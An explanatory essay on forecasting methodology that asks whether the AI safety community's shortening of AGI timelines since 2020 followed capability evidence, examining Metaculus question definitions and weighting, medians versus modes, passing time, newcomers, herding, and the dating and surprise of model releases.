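# Did shorter AGI timelines in the AI safety community follow the evidence?

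## The claim that shorter timelines followed evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do. People who work on the risks of advanced AI have spent years forecasting when it will arrive, and they call these forecasts timelines. Since 2020 most of them have shortened their timelines, some by decades. They usually say they did so because AI systems were more capable than they had expected.

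A timeline is properly stated as a probability distribution over possible dates. One contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it would be within five. Most people quote only the median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

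A small change of opinion can move a median by many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance in 2018 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and 40% in early 2020. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tentatively translates those answers into medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a change of ten percentage points moved the median by twenty years. By November 2020 he was giving a 50% chance by 2030, but for a different event, the "point of no return". The fall from 2070 to 2030 therefore reflects both a change in his views and a change in the event he was forecasting.

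A shift is a change in a forecast beyond what the passing of time alone would produce. Time shortens the wait, so someone who said "thirty years" in 2020 and "twenty-five years" in 2025 named 2050 both times. Time also rules out early dates, which moves the median later. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving that year and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, she drops that 20% and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%. Her new median is the date by which she had originally given AGI a 60% chance of arriving (the 20 points she dropped plus half of the remaining 80), which is after 2030. So a forecaster who keeps naming the same date as years pass without AGI has become slightly more bullish.

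The safety community here means the researchers, forecasters and writers who work on or argue about risks from advanced AI. Much of the arguing happens in public, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a similar site. The community is small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that two of its most quoted members, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, and Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

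The longest public record of changing AGI forecasts comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, so its forecasts aren't limited to one circle of friends. For questions about timing, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates and can revise it until the question closes. The site's "community prediction" is the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters compete for scores and prizes but stake no money. They explain their reasoning in comments and, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, learn from each other there. The AGI question is one of the site's most cited. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that its median moved from about fifty years away in 2020 to the year 2031 by December 2024.

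Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. AGI questions stay open for years, and anyone who forecasts after that initial period can see the community prediction before entering their own. Metaculus scores forecasts only when a question resolves, so forecasters also get no correction from an AGI question until then.

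### Two versions of the claim

Forecasters tend to state the claim modestly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a group that is "monitoring the evidence as it comes in" and adjusting. In that update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A few months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they revise "as new evidence comes in and new analyses are done". To their credit, they acknowledge that new analyses, and not only new evidence, change their forecasts.

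The strong version of the claim is that every shift in timelines was a response to new capability evidence, meaning information about what AI systems can do or how fast they improve. The weak version is that the overall shortening since 2020 was a response to such evidence, even if some individual shifts had other causes.

The strong version is false if taken literally. In the comments under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster reported moving slightly later, mostly because they had thought more carefully about what their views should be. How often such shifts happen, and in which direction, is still an open question. The weak version holds if shifts without evidence behind them go both ways and roughly cancel, but it is doubtful if they lean toward earlier dates.

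The weak version, by contrast, is too easy to confirm. AI improved and forecasts shortened over the same six years, but any two trends will correlate, however loosely they are connected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI company leaders mostly erred slightly in the other direction. This is good evidence that forecasts *should* have shortened, but it doesn't show why they did.

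The weak version would be false if nearly all the shortening came from newcomers joining the community and people copying each other's forecasts. It would also be doubtful if timelines had shortened just as fast when AI progress met or fell short of expectations as when it exceeded them.

### Five explanations for the same movement

According to this claim, people shortened their timelines in response to public evidence, such as a company's release of a model or a researcher's published measurement. Such evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster expected, so a model that does exactly what someone predicted gives that person no reason to revise.

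New arguments or models can change a forecast even when the data stay the same. The AI Futures Project's original model extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizon (how long a coding task an AI can handle) to a milestone called the Automated Coder. But Lifland and colleagues concede that it's unclear what task length corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend bends upward as developers put more computing power and better algorithms into their systems, which leads to "vastly different predictions". Someone who changes their mind about the shape of the curve can therefore move their forecast by years without new data. In August 2026 the group added two further methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one based on company revenue. Its dates hardly moved, though its confidence rose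 somewhat.

Private evidence is capability evidence that insiders see before the public does. In 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR published the report on November 5, but according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. People who saw the full version therefore have evidence that outsiders can't check.

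Timelines may also spread through social influence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, raises the suspicion that few of the people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves. If so, the post argues, people are treating each other's numbers as independent opinions when they may all come from the same ten or so people.

Finally, a group's median can move because different people are forecasting. Metaculus's help pages include an example of this, meant to explain how withdrawing a forecast works. Alex forecasts 80% for five days. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%. The community prediction falls from 70% to 60% when Cedar joins, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws, though none of the three has changed a number. This concern is relevant to AGI timelines because 80,000 Hours suspects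 that Metaculus's AGI forecasts come from people who are unusually interested in AI.

Each explanation predicts something different about a record of dated forecasts.

| Why forecasts moved | What the record should then look like |
|---|---|
| Public evidence | Shifts bunch up after surprising results, even among people who never talk to each other, and go later after disappointments |
| New arguments or models | Shifts follow an essay or a revised model, in either direction, with no new data nearby |
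| Private evidence | Insiders move first, and the public learns the reason later |
| Social influence | People converge on forecasters they know or admire, and move when those forecasters publish, even if nothing else has happened |
| A changed set of forecasters | The median moves while the people who forecast on both dates stay put |

Several of these can operate at once, and in November 2026 they probably did. Within weeks of METR's report, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government would come within six months. The report was public but its core was private, and the prominent people reacting to it belonged to the small community that had produced it. The causes can also reinforce each other. A famous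 release may change some minds and, by making AI a popular subject, bring new forecasters to Metaculus in the same month.

### What the order of events can't settle

Checking whether timelines shortened before or after the evidence appeared is not enough to settle the claim.

Someone who moved their AGI forecast from 2031 to 2028 a week after METR's report may have done so because they read the report, or because they read Kokotajlo's reaction and moved toward him. The date of the shift would be the same either way, and their explanation may well be too, since people who copy Kokotajlo tend to cite whatever he cited.

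Shortening a timeline early can be reasonable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many of the November revisions made up for an earlier failure to update. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own internal pace, and that nobody should have needed METR's visit to believe them. If he is right, someone who shortened their timeline months earlier because of those statements was responding to evidence, even though the change looks premature if we count only evidence from November 5 onward. An insider with private evidence or an outsider with a good argument could also have moved early, but so could someone who merely guessed, so an early shift alone doesn't show whether a person had good reasons for it.

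### Deference and herding

Copying another person's forecast is sometimes reasonable. Deference means that forecasters move toward someone's forecast because they think that person knows more. Herding means that they move toward others' forecasts for social reasons, or by more than the information in those forecasts warrants.

Suppose you think there is an even chance of rain, and you take an umbrella because your neighbour, who has just checked the radar, is taking one. That is sensible deference. Then you pass ten people with umbrellas, all of whom copied the same neighbour. You are herding if you treat them as ten separate checks of the radar, or if you carry an umbrella only because you'd feel silly without one.

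Suppose one check of the radar doubles the odds of rain. Starting from even odds, one check raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Ten independent checks would raise them to 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%. Ten reports of the same check still warrant only 67%, but someone who mistakes them for independent checks would be nearly certain of rain.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* warns about this mechanism. People hear the same view from many people and conclude that the community has mostly worked out the question. The post also predicts that subgroups will form whose members talk mostly to each other and settle on similar dates without good reason. It recommends that people say whom they are deferring to, as in "I just defer to Ajeya’s timelines". The contributor to *Broad Timelines* did something similar, noting that deferring to other experts would not move their dates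 much later.

People can disagree about how much deference is warranted. Because the key evidence in METR's report is redacted, readers have to decide how far to trust METR, and Mother Jones cites critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. A reader who trusts METR completely and one who discounts it heavily could update by very different amounts without either of them herding.

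Herding can also push forecasts in either direction. It can make them too late in a community where distant dates sound respectable, or too early in one where everybody is alarmed. The same is true of what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy earlier forecasts one after another and stop adding information of their own.

### The order of the test

These causes overlap, so the order of checking them matters. The first step is to compare only forecasts that use similar definitions, adjust for the passing of time, and separate newcomers from people who changed their minds. The second is to date the evidence, including when insiders could have seen it, and estimate how much it surprised people at the time. The changes in forecasts can then be matched to the evidence.

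This section then considers the reasons forecasters gave for changing their timelines. When a new argument and a new measurement appeared at the same time, those reasons can help show which one prompted the change. The section then considers the direction and size of the changes. People who respond to evidence should sometimes lengthen their timelines, and each change should be about as large as the surprise warrants.

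Herding has to be considered last. When many people move their timelines in the same direction in the same month, they may be copying one another or reacting to the same surprise, so one first needs to estimate how much of the movement the evidence can explain.

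## How to read a record of changing forecasts

A published AGI date can move without anyone changing their mind. The forecaster may be predicting a different event, or summarizing the same distribution differently. Time may have passed, or new people may have joined the group. Someone may also have worked out the number years later from an answer to another question.

### Definitions

People often quote two long-running Metaculus questions about AGI as if they were one. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened in January 2020. Its author conceded that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than an existing question about human-machine intelligence parity, and Metaculus now calls it the "weakly general AI" question. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 with harder tests. A prediction market, also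 titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the harder question's criteria.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pass | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
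| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to); 75th percentile on SAT maths, from images of the pages | Questions from many fields of expertise; programming problems from a benchmark called APPS |
| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car |

Both questions require a single system to pass every test. On the weak question, the system should also be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs. The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly claim to have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by vote.

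A forecast on this question is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will run these tests and how three judges would rule. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A forecaster who came to expect lenient judges could move her date years earlier without changing her view of AI.

The median forecasts on the two questions are years apart. In a copy of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from the end of October 2025, the median is October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the harder one. Journalists tend to pick the more exciting number. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after GPT-4 came out, took its headline from the weak question. The median was then January 2026 for that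 question and October 2031 for the harder one. A reader who compared that headline with the June 2033 median would conclude that Metaculus forecasters had moved their AGI date back seven years, when the median on the harder question had moved back twenty months.

Readers can also misread a single forecaster's numbers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In January 2026 the group published a list of corrections after newspapers reported that it had pushed back its dates. Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied that the group was once confident a major milestone would arrive in 2027. In fact 2027 was its modal year, the most likely one, which is compatible with thinking that AGI will probably arrive later.

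Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the rest spread over later years. Her mode is 2027. Her probabilities add up to 48% by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2031, so her median is 2031. If she tells one reporter her mode and later tells another her median, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by four years.

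The Washington Post made roughly this comparison when it compared the old mode, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new medians. His median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 by January 2026, but measuring from 2027 overstates the change by a year.

The Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror also compared the old mode with the date that the group's new model gives when every input is at its median. That date can differ a lot from the model's median date. If AGI required two stages of work, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other, the median for each stage would be two years, and a model run on median inputs would give four years. But the nine equally likely combinations would take 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is ten because five of them include a nine-year stage.

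Worse, the same four newspapers presented results as Kokotajlo's view that were based on the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, which the model's website used by default. Lifland's own forecasts also differed from the model's output. His median for the Automated Coder milestone was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after Automated Coder.

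To be fair to the journalists, the group admits it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

### Passing time

Once the definitions match, we need to know how a forecast would have changed if the only new evidence had been that AGI had not yet arrived. That depends on the shape of its probability distribution.

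If a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, her median arrival date moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI, provided she learns nothing else. This hazard rate means that, however long she has already waited, the chance of AGI arriving in the next short stretch of time is 5% multiplied by the length of that stretch in years. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is then e^(−0.05*t*), which falls to one half after ln 2 / 0.05 = 13.9 years. (If 5% is the chance over each whole calendar year, the figure is 13.5.) Her median is therefore always 13.9 years away. At the start of 2025 it is late 2038, and at the start of 2030, if AGI hasn't arrived, it is late 2043.

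Suppose a forecaster in 2025 spreads his probability of AGI's arrival evenly from 2025 to 2065, which gives a median of 2045. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, he spreads all his probability evenly over the remaining 35 years, and his median becomes 2047.5. His median date has moved half a year later for each year that passed, while his median wait has fallen from 20 years to 17.5.

More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving by date *x*. If AGI hasn't arrived by now, and nothing else has changed, the new median *m* satisfies

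*F*(*m*) = ½ + ½*F*(now).

*m* slips at a rate equal to the probability density now divided by twice the density at the median. Under a constant hazard rate, the density at the median is always half the density now, so *m* slips by one year per year. For the even spread, the two densities are equal, so *m* slips by half a year per year. If someone thought AGI was three times as likely to arrive this year as in her median year, her median would slip by a year and a half per year. If she thought AGI was almost impossible this year, it would hardly slip.

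Passing time alone can never make a forecaster's median date earlier. So if the date moves earlier, all of that movement is a shift, and the true shift is usually larger. A date that moves later might not be a shift at all. Kokotajlo named 2027 in December 2022 and again in January 2025. Keeping the same date after two years without AGI amounts to a small move toward shorter timelines.

Measuring forecasts in "years until AGI" has the opposite bias. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the harder Metaculus question shows a median of September 2032, nine months earlier than the median at the end of October. The median wait fell by more than thirteen months, from about 7.6 years to 6.5, but over four of those months are the time that passed between the two copies.

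The median forecast on the same question may later show a large apparent delay. In the October 2025 copy, the middle half of the community's distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, so forecasters collectively put about a 25% chance on AGI by October 2028. If that date passes without AGI and everyone removes the missed years from their forecast without otherwise changing it, the new median will be the old 62.5th percentile, which lies between June 2033 and June 2045. That shift would come only from the passage of time, so a headline saying that forecasters had lost faith in AGI would be wrong.

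### Who is forecasting

In April 2022, the number of people forecasting on the Metaculus question about weak AGI rose from 284 to 354 within a month. The median forecast fell by about six years around then, just after several notable AI papers came out, so new forecasters and new evidence arrived at about the same time.

If each forecaster names a single date, all forecasters count equally, and none of the original 284 changes their date, the 70 newcomers alone could move the median from the 50th percentile of the original group's dates to about the 38th. This would happen if all the newcomers named very early dates. The median of all 354 dates lies between the 177th and 178th earliest. The newcomers would take the first 70 places, so the median would fall between the 107th and 108th earliest dates from the original group.

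Under equal weighting, 70 newcomers could have lowered the median to about the 38th percentile of the old forecasts at most, and only if they had all forecast early dates. If 50 had forecast early dates and 20 late ones, the median would have fallen only to about the 45th percentile, and if they had split evenly, it would not have moved. The size of the shift in years depends on how spread out the old forecasts were. If those between the 38th and 50th percentiles were all within two years of each other, newcomers could have made the median at most two years earlier.

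But Metaculus doesn't weight forecasters equally. It keeps each person's most recent forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. The weights are meant to let about √*N* new or revised forecasts substantially change the community prediction when *N* people have forecast. For 354 people, that is about 19. The newest 25 of those 354 forecasts count for slightly more than the other 329 put together.

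So the 38th percentile isn't a limit on the published number. If all 70 newcomers forecast after everyone else, they would hold about seven eighths of the total weight, and the community prediction would fall among their dates whatever the original 284 believed. This is an extreme case, because some of the 284 probably also revised their forecasts that month, which would have put them back among the newest.

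As a Metaculus employee points out in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forecast's weight depends on how many others came after it, not on its date. On a question that gets few new forecasts, a two-year-old forecast can still be the most influential one. When 70 people forecast at once, the forecast that had been the newest drops to about a seventh of the weight of the latest one, even if it is only a day old.

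This also gives people who have changed their minds more weight in the median, because they have a reason to come back and enter a new forecast. People who haven't changed their minds can "reaffirm" their old forecast so that it counts as recent again, but they have much less reason to do so. The published median can therefore move further than a typical forecaster did, even if no new forecasters join.

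To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The AGI questions opened in 2020 and close around 2200, so 10% is about eighteen years. A forecast made in 2026 and then forgotten would stay active until about 2044.

The best way to see whether forecasters changed their minds is to follow the same people from one date to the next. Without individual forecasts, readers can at least check whether the number of forecasters changed, since a median can move because different people are forecasting. The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weak AGI had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020, while the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. Even if all of the original 20 were still there, they made up less than 3% of the later group, so we can learn very little from the two medians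 about how far any individual moved.

### Numbers worked out afterwards

Some of the medians in the record were inferred from other probabilities the forecaster gave. For example, the AI Futures Project tentatively converted Kokotajlo's early estimates of a 30% and a 40% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 into medians of about 2070 and 2050. Converting 30% by 2040 into a median requires an assumption about when the probability reaches 50%, which he hadn't specified.

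| Assumption about later years | Median implied in 2018 | Median implied in early 2020 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 2055 | 2045 | 10 years |
| Constant hazard rate | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years |
| AI Futures Project's estimate | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |

The same two answers give a change of ten years or twenty, depending on an assumption that someone else made afterwards. Comparing the probabilities themselves is better because it doesn't require anyone to guess a median. Under either of the first two assumptions, two years without AGI would alone have lowered his 30% to about 28%. He said 40%, so his real shift was about 12 percentage points toward earlier dates.

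Other numbers are uncertain because they rely on memory. The group's 2029 median for Kokotajlo in August 2021 comes from his later account of his views at the time. For Lifland in 2021, the group lists 2060 because he later described his views as "roughly similar" to those of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's forecast was for "transformative AI", which need not mean the same thing as AGI. These are reasonable ways to fill gaps, but a graph shows the resulting estimates with the same kind of dot as forecasts recorded at the time.

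Rounding alone can make a forecast appear to change. The group plots a forecast that gives only a year at the middle of that year, so "2030" becomes 2030.5, while "end of 2029" becomes 2030.0. Kokotajlo said roughly the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November. His forecast moves half a year later on the graph, but he may have meant the same date both times.

### A checklist for a moved date

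1. Write down the exact event behind each date, and whether the number is a mode, a median or a model's output. If these differ between the two dates, don't subtract one from the other.
2. Estimate where the forecast would be if only time had passed. When all you have is a median, allow for a slip of somewhere between half a year and a year per year, and more if the forecaster thought AGI was imminent.
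3. Use people who forecast on both dates. If you only have a group's median, check how many people joined and how the group weights them.
4. Use what forecasters said at the time, in the form they said it. If you have to convert a probability into a median, try more than one shape of distribution and report the range.

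## Dating the capability evidence and measuring surprise

Capability evidence is as hard to date as the forecasts are. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. An employee who tried the model and shortened their timeline in autumn 2022 would have seemed to outsiders to have done so for no reason.

Even the public date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists two for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model with some test results, and 16 April 2025, when people could use it. A search for reactions that starts in April will miss almost four months of them.

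Each piece of evidence needs three dates: when insiders knew, when the public could know, and when most people noticed. In the table below, an empty cell for insiders means only that they knew by publication at the latest. The dates for wide attention are rough. The task lengths are METR's time horizons, which are how long a human programmer would take to do coding tasks that a model completes about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists these horizons for the best-known models.

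| Evidence | Insiders knew | Public | Wide attention | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law paper (OpenAI) | | January 2020 | Mid-2020, with GPT-3 | A language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | | May 2020 | Summer 2020 | A large model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | | March 2022 | Spring 2022, among researchers | With the same computing power, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one |
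| PaLM (Google) | | April 2022 | Spring 2022, among researchers | Growing to 540 billion parameters still brought gains, including in multi-step reasoning |
| Gato (DeepMind) | | May 2022 | Spring 2022, among researchers | One network can play video games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Early 2022, for the underlying model | 30 November 2022 | December 2022 to January 2023 | A free chat window, and a model trained to hold a conversation |
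| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Same week | Coding tasks of about 4 minutes, up from about 30 seconds |
| o1 (OpenAI) | | 12 September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full model) | September 2024 | Models do much better if developers train them to reason at length before answering; tasks of about 40 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | | 20 December 2024 (results), 16 April 2025 (model) | December 2024 | Another large jump on hard maths and reasoning tests, three months after o1's preview |
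| METR's task-length paper | | 19 March 2025 | March and April 2025 | Six years of models on one scale, with task length doubling about every seven months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | | 7 August 2025 | Same week | Tasks of about 3 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | | 18 November and 11 December 2025 | Same weeks | Two records on a broad capability index in just over three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | Tasks of about 12 hours, very roughly |
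| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | | 9 June 2026 | Same week | A narrow record on the same index |
| METR's report on Anthropic | July to October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Same week | Progress inside one company had roughly doubled in speed |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 Astra | | 9, 10 and 17 November 2026 | Same weeks | New flagships from all three big US developers within ten days |

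A few members of the safety community who don't work at AI companies also saw capability evidence before other forecasters could. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its staff got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment in spring 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR began a later 11-week visit to Anthropic on 12 August. Three unreleased models finished training there between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

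The newest entries are also the hardest to interpret. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 14 and a half hours, then lowered it to 12, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had managed about six hours, so the interval is compatible with anything from no improvement to an elevenfold one. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left METR little basis for setting an upper limit. The problem remained on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

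### How much of ChatGPT was new

ChatGPT changed how the public thought about AI more than any other release in the table, but OpenAI hadn't expected it to. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and released it partly to collect feedback on its flaws. "We didn’t want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, told him. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some employees worried that people would find it boring. They had some reason to, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had come out a few months earlier and flopped.

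MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023. Khaleej Times, citing two people who knew the figures, gives more than 30 million at about the same time. Either number would have made ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing software products ever.

METR's later measurements support the view that most of this was attention. GPT-3 could do coding tasks of about 9 seconds. GPT-3.5, the improved version behind ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and METR dates that model to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The bigger jump was to GPT-4's 4 minutes, and the public saw it less than four months after ChatGPT came out. (Coding tasks are a narrow measure, and they leave out whatever OpenAI gained by training the model to hold a conversation.)

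People who shortened their timelines in December 2022 were not necessarily overreacting. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, includes a good defence of them. Some people argue that everyone should have updated years earlier, because insiders had already used such models. One commenter replied that news about AGI had sounded as breathless as a crypto scam to an outsider, and that only direct access let him tell a model that worked from one that didn't, such as IBM's Watson. He therefore had no reliable evidence of the capability until well after it existed.

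ChatGPT also showed that ordinary people wanted to use language models, which made companies more likely to spend heavily on better ones. By February 2023, Microsoft had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was building the technology into Office and Bing, according to MIT Technology Review. A forecaster who expected more spending to bring AGI closer could reasonably have shortened her timeline because of that, even if the chatbot itself hadn't impressed her.

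How much ChatGPT should have changed a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knew. A researcher who had used GPT-3.5 for months learned little from ChatGPT about what AI could do, though perhaps something about demand for it. Someone who had only read about language models learned much more. If both changed their forecasts by the same amount, at least one was probably responding to the excitement around ChatGPT.

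### Why only surprise should move a forecast

Suppose Ana and Ben each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. A company is about to test its new model on a hard exam, and both think a pass is more likely if AGI is close. Ana is unsure whether the model will pass, while Ben is nearly certain it will.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if AGI will arrive by 2035 | 80% | 98% |
| Chance of a pass if it won't | 40% | 94% |
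| Overall chance of a pass | 60% | 96% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035, after a pass | 67% | 51% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035, after a failure | 25% | 25% |

The model passes the exam. Beforehand, Ana gave a 60% chance that it would pass, and a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it would pass and AGI would arrive by 2035. Her new forecast for AGI by 2035 is therefore 40/60, or 67%. Ben makes the same calculation, and his forecast moves by one percentage point. The result should change his forecast much less than Ana's because he already expected it.

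Before the exam, the average of Ana's two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equaled her old one: 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%. This is true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If Ana expected the next few models to shorten her timeline on average, she should have shortened it already.

There is also a limit on how much a result can do. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*, divided by the old one, is

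*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(*H*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E*), which is at most 1 / *P*(*E*).

A result that a forecaster thought 80% likely can therefore raise her probability of AGI by 2035 by at most a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. A result that she thought 10% likely could raise it up to tenfold, but a surprising result doesn't have to change it at all. If a model is unexpectedly good at crosswords, and she thinks this was equally unlikely whether or not AGI arrives by 2035, the result gives her no reason to change her forecast.

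People split in this way over METR's November report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while Zvi had already made his big revisions.

People are bad at remembering what they used to expect, especially once they know what happened. The best measure of surprise is therefore a probability that somebody wrote down beforehand.

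### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict things, collected many such probabilities in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI and other possible catastrophes (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They forecast alone and then refined their numbers in teams, in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about outcomes too far off to check, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

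Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. By then, forecasters could have read about Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, so later surprises were about progress beyond those results. ChatGPT was released a month later. GPT-4 had finished training but wasn't yet public.

Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The last two columns apply the 1/*P*(*E*) limit to those probabilities.

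| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Limit for experts | Limit for superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 4.7 times | 10.8 times |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 4 times | 13.9 times |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 11.6 times | 43 times |

Models did better than both groups had anticipated on all four questions. Errors that all go the same way are more informative than a low probability alone, which can mislead because even a good forecaster gives a low probability to any one narrow range of scores. This pattern is the best evidence in the record that AI progress after October 2022 should have shortened many people's timelines.

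The superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, but they didn't generally underestimate new technology. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, for instance. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Some of the surprise was avoidable, however. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Someone who had relied on that trend might therefore have had less to update on than the forecasters did.

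The experts' better results on these four questions also aren't enough reason to trust them about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on several subjects and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Few participants were AI experts, and only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI. The forecasts also aren't independent, because people worked in teams.

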